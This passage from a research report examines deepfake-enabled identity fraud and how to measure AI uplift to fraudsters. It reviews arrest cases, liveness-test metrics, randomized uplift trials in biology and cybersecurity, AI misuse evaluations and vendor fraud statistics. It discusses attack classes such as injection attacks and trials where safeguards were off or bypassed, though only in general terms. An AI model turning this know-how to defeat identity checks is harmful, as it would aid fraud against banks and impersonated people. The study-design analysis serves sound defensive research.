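In another Brazilian case, police arrested a man accused of using large photographs of his victims to get into their mobile banking accounts and take out loans, according to Finextra's *Cops arrest man for taping photos to a dummy*. Certification laboratories routinely test products against photographs, so if photographs repeatedly fooled a certified product running the tested version and settings, that would be serious evidence against the test. But it is unknown whether the banking apps were certified, and the man was only a suspect when Finextra published its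 article.

SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) describes the arrest of a man accused of trying 38 times to impersonate 30 people. The target was a company that the Spanish authorities had approved to issue digital certificates, which people use to log in to services and sign documents. He allegedly used deepfakes and forged documents in live video checks, until his software failed for a moment and the camera showed his real face. SC Media does not report how many attempts succeeded, so the case does not show how often the company's checks failed.

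Permission to issue certificates also doesn't show that a laboratory had tested the company's liveness check, and it isn't known whether one had. The European rule requiring such companies to have an accredited laboratory test their injection defences doesn't take effect until the end of 2026.

The Spanish figures also show that some limits on attempts can achieve little. The suspect averaged fewer than 1.3 attempts per victim, so a limit of five per identity would probably have blocked few attempts. Police linked him to 24 devices, and if he had spread his attempts evenly across them, he would have averaged fewer than two attempts per device.

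A similar claim about a Dutch bank needs more caution. Disrupts' *Fintech built its front door around a face* claims that one fraudster used deepfakes to open 46 accounts at ABN AMRO. The article was drafted with AI and built around a company founder's views, so it is weak evidence for a specific number of crimes. It is also unknown whether the bank's check was certified. A court judgment or a statement from the bank would be much better evidence.

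### Losses that involved no biometric check

Some of the largest losses that newspapers associate with deepfakes involve deceiving people. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) reports that fraudsters used AI impersonation to steal €95 million from Fideuram. Firc and colleagues mention a widely reported case in which an employee authorised a $25 million transfer after a video call with a fake finance director. Neither loss is evidence about the quality of liveness tests, because an employee who trusts a familiar face on a call isn't running one. A bank that responded by buying a better liveness check for new customers would still be exposed to the same deception. Requiring staff to confirm large transfers through a separate channel would address it more directly.

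### What the cases support

The German product in the 2022 study shows that a vendor can pass a presentation test and still offer a service that accepts most injected fakes. Tschirsich's demonstration shows that several authorities can approve a method that a researcher with cheap equipment can defeat. Neither case shows what share of certified or approved systems have the same weakness.

None of these cases clearly belongs in the first row of the scheme. That row is for certified products that, in the version and settings the laboratory tested, accept a covered attack much more often than the certificate allows. This is only weak evidence that the tests are sound, because the certification status of most of the systems is unknown. In news reports, an incident that did contradict a certificate might look exactly like the Brazilian photograph case.

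None of the cases clearly involves a change of version or setting either, but outsiders would rarely notice one. The version can matter a lot. Biometric Update's *Many smartphones don't detect face biometrics spoofs or properly warn consumers* reports tests by the consumer organisation Which?, which found that Samsung's Galaxy S26 detects presentation attacks adequately but the S25 does not. A customer who relied on a review of one model could be badly wrong about the other.

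Those phone tests also include a count of the systems that passed, which collections of incidents lack. Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022, and printed photographs unlocked 133 of them (64%) but not the other 75. The 64% is a failure rate for the phones in the sample, but it can't be applied to banks because unlocking a phone is a different task from opening a bank account.

Research papers and news reports don't show what share of certified products can be beaten. Researchers who attacked 50 certified products, beat five and published only their successes would produce the same five papers as researchers who attacked only five and beat them all. Researchers also have good reasons to choose targets that they expect to be weak, or that many people use, so even a complete list of their attempts wouldn't be a random sample.

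Crime records are biased in the other direction, because a bank may never notice a successful fraud, or may notice it and keep quiet. The Shanghai group had been active since 2018, and the Spanish suspect's own software exposed him. Someone with more reliable software might still be committing fraud, so arrests probably overrepresent careless offenders. Published research may therefore exaggerate how often systems fail while police records understate it, and we can't assume the two errors cancel out.

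The cases are equally poor evidence of what AI contributed. Attackers could exploit the flaws described in *Living a Lie* without synthetic media, and the Chaos Computer Club emphasised that Tschirsich had used long-established technology rather than deepfakes. Counting every defeated identity check as AI-enabled fraud would wrongly include both.

FIDO already requires vendors to write an impact report when someone finds a vulnerability in a certified product. If FIDO published a short, anonymous version giving the type of certificate, the software version, the class of attack and whether the media went through the camera, readers could tell whether the test was faulty or had never covered the attack. None of these details would explain how to repeat the attack, which vendors might worry about.

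## What AI uplift means and how a study of identity fraud would measure it

Uplift is the change in an attacker's success, time or cost caused by access to an AI system, compared with the same attacker without it. One person can't attempt their first fraud both with AI and without it, so researchers randomly assign people to two groups, which makes the groups similar on average. They give only one group access to the AI system and treat the difference in results as the effect of access. If researchers only observed that fraudsters who use AI succeed more often, they couldn't tell whether AI had helped or whether better fraudsters were quicker to adopt it.

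Leading AI organisations define "uplift" in contradictory ways, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). RAND, a research institute, counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute applies the word to the ways bad actors might use AI to cause harm. OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, with no human participants involved. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the word also suggests an improvement, although some trials find none.

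Uplift differs from capability, which is what a model can do. A model might produce a perfect copy of Ana's voice but add little to fraudsters' success if they could already get good enough recordings, or if few of them could work out how to use it. Uplift also differs from attack success, which is the share of attacks that work, because measuring uplift requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI. It differs too from prevalence, which is how often a type of fraud occurs. If every fraudster switched to AI for convenience, all identity fraud would involve AI, even if nobody's chance of success rose.

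### A twelvefold uplift and a doubled APCER

The figures in this example are invented. Novices try to open a bank account in someone else's name. They have to make a usable fake, get it past the liveness check, and then pass the bank's other checks:

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices who make a usable fake | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Usable fakes that pass the liveness check | 2% | 4% | 2 |
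| Those that also pass the other checks | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Novices who succeed | 0.1% | 1.2% | 12 |

The last row is the product of the other three:

without AI: 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.001

with AI: 0.60 × 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.012

The uplift is twelvefold, or 1.1 percentage points. If 10,000 novices tried, about 120 would succeed with AI and about 10 without it. A laboratory that tested the liveness check with both kinds of fake would find that the APCER had doubled, but it would not measure the sixfold increase in the number of people who have a usable fake to present.

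The APCER can even fall while uplift is positive. Suppose AI helped 60% of novices make a usable fake, but these fakes were mediocre and only 1% passed the liveness check. The APCER would be half what it was without AI, but 0.3% of novices would succeed, three times as many as without AI.

The APCER can also rise without any uplift, for example if a vendor loosens the threshold or a laboratory starts using better handmade masks. If a looser threshold doubled the pass rate for every kind of fake, the APCER would double in both columns of the table and the uplift would still be twelvefold. A routine liveness test can't distinguish these causes from uplift because it has no group of attackers without AI. A rising APCER is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure uplift.

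Even a fair comparison between AI-made fakes and others can mislead, because different people made them. The 10% of novices who can manage without AI are probably the most skilled. Suppose that with AI, 8% of their fakes pass the liveness check, while 3.2% pass among the other 50% of novices, who couldn't have made a fake on their own. The average is still 4%:

(10 × 8% + 50 × 3.2%) ÷ 60 = 4%

AI quadruples the pass rate for skilled novices, from 2% to 8%, but the average only doubles because it includes less skilled novices. Comparing everyone who started in each group, whether or not they produced anything, avoids this problem.

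### Why few studies cover the whole chain

A trial of the whole chain would need a lot of people. The usual approximation for the number in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance, called the trial's power, of detecting a difference of the expected size. With success rates of 0.1% and 1.2%, n is roughly 830, so the two groups together need about 1,660 people.

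Even then, the researchers should expect only about one success without AI and ten with it. If two people happened to succeed without AI instead of one, the estimated uplift would fall from tenfold to fivefold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the required sample to about 1,410 people per group.

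Studying a single stage can take much less work. By the same formula, a trial of whether AI helps novices make a usable fake needs only about 11 people per group if 10% succeed without AI and 60% succeed with it, although the approximation is rough for such small numbers. Showing that the liveness pass rate rises from 2% to 4% would take about 1,140 independent attacks with each kind of fake. The total of about 2,280 is similar to the 2,100 attacks in a FIDO test, and a laboratory can carry them out without recruiting a novice for each one.

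The drawback is that somebody has to combine the results, and multiplying the ratios gives the right answer only if the fakes in the second study resemble those that novices made in the first. If laboratory staff make all the second study's fakes, the product of the two ratios may not describe any real group of attackers. A single-stage study can also miss uplift elsewhere. One of the 16 researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift along one path doesn't rule it out along the others.

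### Choosing the baseline

The size of the uplift depends on what the comparison group can use. To continue the invented example, suppose novices with the newest model succeed 1.2% of the time:

| What the comparison group has | Its success rate | Uplift from the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| No digital tools | 0.02% | 60-fold |
| The ordinary internet, without AI | 0.1% | 12-fold |
| Last year's AI models | 0.8% | 1.5-fold |

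All three ratios could be correct. The first has little practical relevance, since almost every fraudster has internet access. The second estimates what AI has contributed in total. The third suits a developer deciding whether to release a new model, because fraudsters can already use older models.

A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor can miss a large cumulative change. Six releases, each with a 1.5-fold uplift over the last, would multiply the success rate by more than 11. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. Measuring against both last year's models and a fixed baseline would reveal the cumulative change.

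The fixed baseline is getting harder to maintain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, discusses studies that limit the comparison group to "2023 level online resources". Search engines now include AI answers, and websites contain text written by AI, so researchers have to block much of the present internet to recreate the old one. No fraudster now faces these conditions, but they are still useful as a fixed point of comparison.

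People in the comparison group may also cheat by using AI, which makes uplift look smaller. If 10% of the novices in the example's comparison group did this and succeeded as often as the group given AI, the comparison group's success rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.21%, and the measured uplift would fall from twelvefold to less than sixfold. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest supplying restricted laptops, separating the groups physically, and offering an amnesty after the study so that people who cheated can admit to it.

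### Choosing the participants and the outcome

Researchers can't recruit a random sample of fraudsters, so they use stand-ins such as students or security professionals. Stand-ins may try less hard because they have nothing to gain from a successful fraud, or take more risks because they can't go to prison. Their experience with AI also matters. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner would probably show little uplift, but might do much better after six months of learning to use the tools. A trial of beginners could therefore underestimate how much the same model helps people a year after its release.

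The study should also report results for novices and experts separately. If AI raises novices' success rate from 0.1% to 1.2% but leaves experts' at 30%, an average over both groups depends mostly on how many of each the researchers recruited. The twelvefold increase for novices would matter much more to a bank that expects many opportunists than to one that mainly faces organised groups.

A study could measure uplift in success, time or cost, and the result also depends on the unit. Suppose AI doesn't change the chance that an attempt succeeds but lets a fraudster make ten attempts in the time one used to take. There would be no uplift in successes per attempt, but successes per week could rise as much as tenfold, depending on how well the bank limits repeated attempts.

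Completion times are hard to compare when most people never finish. If researchers time only those who succeed, AI might appear to slow people down, because it enables some slower people to finish who otherwise wouldn't. Researchers can avoid this by following everyone to the end of the study and comparing how many in each group have finished by each day.

### Trials in biology and cybersecurity

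The largest public trial of AI help with hands-on laboratory work is a good guide to running such a study. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. The participants worked alone through up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, on tasks that modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

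All participants had four hours of training in using AI before learning their group, so the trial measured access to AI more than familiarity with it. The researchers supplied the laptops and blocked AI tools for the internet group, though four of its members later admitted to occasional AI use. Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples did not. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began, so they could not afterwards present the most striking result as the main one.

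The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the trial is consistent with AI having made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

The result is so imprecise because the researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial of identity fraud could be even less likely to detect uplift. If Hong and colleagues' groups had attempted the hypothetical fraud above, there would be a 37% chance that nobody in either group succeeded, despite a twelvefold uplift.

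Measuring intermediate steps helped. People with AI did better than people without it at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days earlier. When the researchers later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered in advance. These results are for models from mid-2025, and current models are much more capable.

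*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a similar problem in a trial that RAND ran for the AI Security Institute. Participants had to carry out three simulated cyberattacks from start to finish, and half of the 157 participants had AI. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills, but most of the estimates were not statistically significant.

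Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave novices the basic skills, or the motivation, to keep going. If the same is true of identity fraud, a test that starts with a finished fake would miss the stage where AI helps most.

The two trials also treated safeguards differently. Hong and colleagues used models with their safety classifiers switched off, while half of the people with AI in the cyber trial had at least one request refused. A trial with safeguards on measures the help ordinary users can get from a product, and one with safeguards off comes closer to measuring what a determined attacker could get by bypassing them. A study of identity fraud would have to state which it measured.

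Results also depend on how closely the task resembles the real activity. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates chemical and biological studies, lists one in which AI made 57 novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks. Hong and colleagues found no comparable effect in the laboratory. The studies used different tasks and people, so the comparison is inexact, but it is a good reason not to treat a written fraud plan as evidence that the fraud would work.

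*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, instead of seeking the statistical power to test whether uplift occurred. Small descriptive studies can show where novices get stuck and what kind of help gets them unstuck, but they can't distinguish a twofold uplift from a twelvefold one. A bank needs at least a rough estimate of the uplift to decide how much to spend on its defences.

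### The closest studies of fraud

No published trial appears to have measured AI uplift to identity fraud by comparing how well people with and without AI do against a remote identity check. Several studies cover parts of the question.

The study closest in subject is *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Security Institute. It tested 14 language models on identity theft, romance scams and the impersonation of company executives. Law enforcement and policy experts helped design the scenarios and the scoring. Another AI model graded each answer from 1 to 6 on how directly a criminal could use it and on how much it offered beyond a web search. The answer was a refusal or only generic information in 88.5% of cases, and a refusal or no better than basic search results in 67.5%.

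Mai and colleagues conclude that the models provided fairly little uplift without extensive efforts to get round their safeguards. Their study measured something closer to the models' capability and willingness to help. Nobody used the answers to attempt a simulated fraud, and the web-search baseline was the experts' judgement of what a search would find, not the results of actual searches. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend comparisons with human performance. They also tested only text. The media that matter for liveness checks are AI-generated images, audio and video, which the AI Security Institute notes may provide a different amount of uplift.

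An older study did have people make fakes. In *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023) gave 39 students two hours to make a video of a particular person saying a set sentence, using any tools they could find. Nine of them (23%) succeeded. In a second session, the researchers supplied tools and tutorials, and 17 of the 29 students who came back (59%) succeeded.

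Both sessions used AI, so the study doesn't measure uplift from AI. The improvement came from guidance, practice, or the loss of ten people who may have been less keen or less able. Dropouts alone don't explain it, because the success rate would still have been 44% if all ten had returned and failed. If a trial gave only the AI group a tutorial, researchers could therefore mistake the tutorial's effect for the effect of AI.

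Human examiners recognised all the finished videos as fake or suspicious. The tools are now more than three years old, so neither the 59% nor the examiners' perfect record is a reliable guide to results today. The study still shows why making a fake and making a fake that works have to be separate outcomes.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compares people and AI in a study of scams that build a false romantic relationship before asking for money. Twenty-two participants completed the study, in which they chatted with one human and one AI without knowing that either was a machine. This design can show whether AI could replace a human scammer, but measuring uplift requires testing a scammer who uses AI, who might do better or worse than a person or an AI alone.

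### How Meta's safety framework treats fraud

Several AI developers publish frameworks describing which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The first version of Meta's framework (Meta, 2025) listed widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams as a catastrophic outcome, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a revised framework in April 2026. The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers fraud, extortion and scams that cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. One of its examples, which is close to identity fraud, is an AI system that creates and manages tens of thousands of social media and financial accounts and gets past verification systems with little human help. A single false account would fall far below the framework's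 threshold.

The revision also changed the baseline. In 2025, Meta defined an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing resources, including existing AI models, and set the cost of black-market services as the benchmark for automated scams. The new test is whether AI makes large-scale scams significantly cheaper or faster than they would be without frontier AI. Under the old definition, a model only slightly better than its predecessors might have shown little uplift, even if those earlier models had already helped fraudsters a lot. The new benchmark makes such gradual change easier to notice but is harder to measure against, because researchers have to estimate what fraud would cost without frontier AI.

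The framework gives no numerical threshold for fraud. For cyberattacks, it requires harder tests once a model solves at least 75% of any category of simple challenges within ten tries. For fraud, Meta's experts identify the main bottlenecks for scammers, design a test for each bottleneck that AI might remove, and then set a threshold. Remote identity checks could be one such bottleneck, and measuring how often scammers beat them with and without AI would suit this approach well.

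In March 2026, Meta also signed a voluntary industry accord against online scams, whose other signatories include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon (Meta, 2026). Such cooperation may reduce fraud, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much any company's models contribute to fraud.

### What transfers from liveness testing

Researchers planning an uplift study could adopt several practices from liveness laboratories:

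| Practice in liveness testing | Use in an uplift study |
|---|---|
| Separate results for each attack species | Shows whether AI helps with one kind of fake but not others |
| Effort ratings | Show a fall in the time, skill or equipment needed, even if few people succeed |
| Tests with genuine users | Confirm that the system still accepts real customers at the threshold used |
| Reporting the worst case | Shows the uplift for an attacker who picks the best method |
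| Confidential attack sets | Allow later studies to repeat the same attacks without publishing them |

The tests with genuine users are easy to overlook because they involve no fraud. If a system rejects everybody, both groups of attackers fail and the uplift appears to be zero. A researcher who knew that the system had also rejected every genuine user would draw no conclusion about AI from this result.

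To report the worst case, an uplift study would look for the species with the largest difference between two rates, instead of the highest single rate. Chance often produces large differences. For example, if AI made no difference to any of 14 species, and researchers tested each at the 5% level, there would be about a 51% chance of at least one apparently significant result. They should therefore repeat the test for the worst species with new participants before relying on the result.

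Liveness testing's choice of attackers doesn't suit an uplift study. Laboratories use trained staff, who already have much of the skill that AI might provide to a novice, so a study that used them would probably understate the effect on beginners. Using cooperative volunteers as victims would also hide part of the effect, because they can supply video of themselves. If a generator mainly helps by turning one ordinary picture into a moving face, it will seem nearly useless to a tester who already has a video.

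A study that started from a finished attack object would miss the sixfold increase in the invented example. The pass marks used in liveness testing don't transfer either, because a certifier has to decide whether a product is good enough, whereas uplift has no natural acceptable level. A twelvefold increase from one in a million might matter less than a 1.2-fold increase from one in ten.

### Consent, sandboxes and publication

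An uplift study would ask ordinary people to attempt a fraud, so they need to know that before they agree to take part. Hong and colleagues obtained written consent and promised that anyone who withdrew would still be paid for their time. The people whose faces or voices the participants copy also have to agree. Mehta and colleagues used a member of their own team for this role.

Victims who give this consent can still be less cooperative than a laboratory's volunteers. They can agree to the use of their likeness without posing for better pictures, and researchers can restrict participants to the kind of material a stranger could find.

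Concealing the purpose of a study is harder to justify, but ethics boards sometimes allow it. Participants in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* learned only afterwards that one of their partners had been an AI. In *Anansi* (2026), researchers studied job scams by posing as victims. An ethics board waived informed consent from the scammers because the risk to them was minimal and they would have behaved differently if they had known. An uplift trial wouldn't need to deceive its participants, since they can know that the fraud is simulated. Bank staff who review the applications might behave differently if they knew, so their employer would have to approve the test and tell them about it afterwards.

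The study should target a sandbox, a separate copy of the system with no real customers, money or credit records. The vendor has to agree to the test and should receive the results. A sandbox protects third parties, but it can't easily reproduce checks that depend on the outside world, such as how long an applicant has had their phone number. The third row of the invented example, the chance of passing the other checks, would therefore be the hardest to measure realistically.

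Participants may use what they learn after the study, even if they gave consent and worked in a sandbox. In a whole-chain trial with 830 people in the AI group, about 500 would leave having made a usable fake. Smaller studies of single stages cost less and limit this risk, particularly if the researchers don't tell participants whether their fakes would have passed.

Researchers also have to decide how much to publish. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assess the risks and authorise publication. Mai and colleagues withheld their prompts and detailed scoring rules, but verified researchers can request them. A study of identity fraud could withhold the tools, the fakes and the names of vulnerable products. It could still publish the number of participants, their experience, the time they had, the baseline, the model versions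 and the results for each broad class of attack.

Withholding too much makes a result impossible to interpret. One interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study complained that developers' reports often omit the basics: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Three of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed were unlikely to be published, because of commercial or security concerns. If researchers are more likely to withhold a study when it finds a large effect, the published trials will understate uplift.

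## What fraud records show about AI's effect

AI might have raised identity fraud outside the laboratory by helping fraudsters make more attempts, succeed more often or spend less on each attempt. It might also have enabled people who couldn't have committed this kind of fraud before. Most published figures count only attempts, and usually only those that a company detected.

Even a real rise in deepfake attempts doesn't have to mean more fraud, because fraudsters may simply have switched from printed photographs.

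### Three industry statistics

Persona (2026), a company that sells selfie checks, counted just over 27 million selfies that failed its liveness checks in early 2026 for reasons related to fraud. Nearly one in four contained AI-generated content:

| | No AI content | AI content |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation attacks | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20%) |
| Injection attacks | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 952,000 (3.5%) |

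The figure is AI's share of failed selfies, not of all applications or of successful frauds. Persona's own software applied the labels, using separate models to check for replayed images, virtual cameras and AI-generated content. If somebody showed an AI-made face on a screen and only the replay model flagged it, the attempt would presumably count as having no AI content.

Persona acknowledges that it treats all of these failures as fraud, although its customers set different thresholds, so the total probably includes some genuine users. It also acknowledges that it counts each repeated attempt separately. Coco Tang, one of its product architects, describes fraud rings that use bots or AI to launch hundreds of thousands of attacks. A single ring that made 500,000 attempts with AI selfies would account for about 8% of the AI selfies in the data.

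A count of failures also leaves out the successful attacks, which are the ones that do the damage. Suppose AI fakes make up just under a quarter of failed selfies, and the software stops 99% of conventional fakes but only 80% of AI fakes. For every 100 failed selfies, about 0.8 conventional fakes and 5.9 AI fakes would have passed, so AI would account for 88% of the successful attacks. Its share of successes would match its share of failures only if the software stopped both kinds equally well.

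The second statistic is a forecast from Shufti, which sells face and document checks. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) reports that Shufti projected a 495% rise over 2025 from its own data on fraud attempts. Nearly all of that rise comes from one category. AI-made documents were 11.9% of the 2025 total, and Shufti expects them to grow by 3,892%. Wholly synthetic faces were 42.3%, with expected growth of 73%. Multiplying each share by its growth gives its contribution to the overall rise:

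documents: 0.119 × 3,892 ≈ 463 percentage points

synthetic faces: 0.423 × 73 ≈ 31 percentage points

That leaves about one of the 495 points for live video deepfakes and face swaps, which together made up almost 46% of the 2025 total. Allowing for rounding, Shufti's forecast implies that these two categories will hardly change. A bank that bought a better selfie check because of the headline would be preparing for attacks that account for very little of the forecast increase.

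Security Management gives percentages but not the number of attempts, and doesn't explain how Shufti recognised a deepfake. If Shufti had found 1,000 deepfakes in 10 million checks in 2025, the forecast would mean about 5,950 in 2026. If the number of checks stayed the same, deepfakes would rise from 0.01% of checks to about 0.06%. AI-made documents would rise from 119 to about 4,750, but Shufti could have missed many in 2025 if its software had only recently been able to recognise them.

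Shufti's *Identity Fraud Report 2026* (2026) uses a more useful denominator, the number of identity checks. It reports that fraud reached 22.49% of checks for cryptocurrency companies in the first half of the year, but that rate includes fraud committed without AI.

The third statistic comes from Entrust, another seller of identity checks. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) attributes it to an article in Help Net Security, which took it from Entrust's own findings. Deepfake detections rose 165% in a year. The base is the previous year's detections, and a better detector can produce such a rise without any change in fraud, as this invented example shows:

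| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that the detector recognises | 30% | 80% |
| Deepfakes recorded | 300 | 800 |
| Deepfakes missed | 700 | 200 |

The company would report a 167% increase in a year when its customers became much safer. It could report a similar increase if it won more customers. This doesn't mean Entrust's figure is wrong, and fraudsters may well have made many more attempts. But we can't tell from the percentage alone how much of the increase came from more attacks, better detection or more business.

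Some of the most quoted figures are forecasts or measures of worry, not counts of fraud. Biometric Update's *Potential for deepfake audio, video to warp reality* (2025) repeats a figure that Persona took from the consultancy Deloitte, which predicted that fraud could be costing banks, other financial firms and their customers $40 billion by 2027. *Deepfakes are overwhelming businesses unprepared to deal with AI threat* (McConvey, 2026) reports that 93% of business leaders fear they are unprepared, a figure from Pindrop, which sells protection against fake voices.

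### What official records count

Official bodies have less commercial interest in the answer, but their records weren't designed to provide it. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center:

| | All | AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Identity theft complaints | 31,675 | 460 | 1.5% |
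| Identity theft losses | $186 million | $1.6 million | 0.9% |

Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million. They differ from identity fraud because the criminal deceives a person instead of defeating an identity check.

The FBI classes a complaint as AI-related if the information in it refers to AI. That could include a complaint about a bogus "AI trading" fund, even if the fraudsters used no AI. It would exclude complaints from victims who never noticed the AI, and the FBI acknowledges that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved.

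Victims of identity theft are even less likely to know whether AI was used. If somebody opens an account in Ana's name, she may eventually get a letter about a debt, but she never sees the selfie that the fraudster submitted, which only the bank or its supplier has. A synthetic identity has no victim who could complain. The 1.5% is therefore very weak evidence of how often identity thieves use deepfakes. It may also be too low, because the crime types listed for AI-related complaints account for only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints.

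The records also show no trend yet, because the FBI's tables for people aged 60 and over mark the AI label as not captured in 2023 or 2024.

Banks are better placed to see a fake selfie. In the United States, they report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In an alert, FinCEN (2024) described an increase since 2023 in reports of suspected deepfakes, often involving forged identity documents. It asked banks to include a specific key term in these reports, which would let it count them.

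FinCEN can produce that kind of count. In September 2026 it published an analysis of 33,904 reports of suspected cryptocurrency investment scams, involving about $12.7 billion. About 1,300 institutions filed the reports, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. FinCEN appears not to have published an equivalent figure for deepfakes.

A count of tagged reports would include more than identity fraud, because the alert covers schemes against banks' customers as well as the banks. The count would also rise as more banks learned about the tag or bought detection software, even if fraud didn't. NASCUS's *FinCEN Alert on Fraud Schemes Involving Deepfake Media Targeting Financial Institutions* lists a hit from deepfake detection software among the warning signs for banks.

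ABA Banking Journal reported that banks also found some deepfake documents only when they investigated accounts that looked suspicious for other reasons, such as a high volume of rejected payments. This is some of the best evidence that deepfakes succeed in practice, because these customers had already opened accounts. It also means the number of known deepfakes depends on how many accounts banks choose to re-examine.

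British records have a similar problem. *Cifas analysis shows UK needs better detection for record identity fraud* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the fraud prevention body Cifas recorded its highest ever number of cases, with identity fraud making up its largest share yet. Those totals are compatible with a large AI effect or none. Police figures are even less detailed, and the Police Foundation, a think tank, notes that they put more than a million recorded offences a year into a single category, "fraud".

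Automated news monitoring doesn't fill the gap. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a database of AI incidents and hazards whose entries include AI-written text. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Undermine Identity Verification, Fueling Fraud in the U.S* covers a survey by Veriff, which sells identity checks, and the research company Kantar. The entry's summary claims that people's inability to recognise deepfakes has caused businesses significant financial harm, but the explanation below it classifies the survey as a hazard because it describes no actual incident of harm. Including such entries in a count of frauds would inflate the count with publicity.

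### The case that AI has changed the scale

The best argument that AI has already changed the scale of fraud is about cost. A fraudster makes money on average if the chance of success multiplied by the payoff exceeds the cost of an attempt. If success is worth $1,000 and an attempt costs $10, the fraudster breaks even when 1% of attempts succeed. If automation cuts the cost to 10 cents, the break-even rate falls to one in 10,000. Attacks that were once unprofitable can then become profitable, even if the fakes are poor.

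Tang's account of fraud rings fits this argument. She calls their mass attacks "fraud slop" and says the rings hope something slips through. Persona's 6.4 million failed AI selfies are a lot for one company in part of a year, even allowing for repeated attempts and false alarms. FinCEN's alert adds evidence from banks, which have less reason than vendors to exaggerate. The FBI also believes AI makes it easier to produce convincing fakes in large quantities.

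The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) predicts that the risk will accelerate over the following 12 to 15 months, partly because of wider access to advanced AI tools and injection attacks that criminals can carry out at scale. *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) reports that Socure, which sells identity checks, found fraudsters targeting more businesses and suggests that AI is bringing in new offenders.

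The arrival of new offenders would be an important change, but a vendor can't easily detect it, because somebody who appears in its data for the first time may have years of experience elsewhere. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) uses posts on underground forums to examine whether AI tools help new or existing users learn cybercrime skills. Forum posts can contain evidence that a rejected selfie can't, such as a beginner explaining what they were unable to do before.

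Evidence on cost is also scarce. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Web fraud enters a new age*, reported in September that complete synthetic identities were on sale for as little as $200. To attribute a fall in price to AI, researchers would need to compare prices for the same product before and after AI generators became available, and rule out other causes, such as a glut of stolen data.

### The case for stolen data, recruited people and weak procedures

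Persona's figures are also the best evidence for the opposite view. More than three quarters of the failed selfies had no detected AI content. Even among injection attacks, which take some technical effort, videos of real people were nearly three times as common as AI selfies. According to Tang, many of these videos come from people whom fraudsters tricked into sharing a selfie or paid without fully explaining its purpose.

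Such material can be very cheap. In early 2025 Persona shared reports of markets selling a real person's details, documents and video selfie together for $12, far less than the $200 for a synthetic identity. The products aren't equivalent and the prices are from different years, but they don't suggest that AI has made real people's data obsolete. Socure is concerned about AI but also emphasises that fraudsters exploit genuine identities. Cifas recorded many more money mules, who let criminals move money through their accounts. Better generators add little to this kind of fraud because the account holder is real. Exploiting the flaws that *Living a Lie* found in apps also required no synthetic media.

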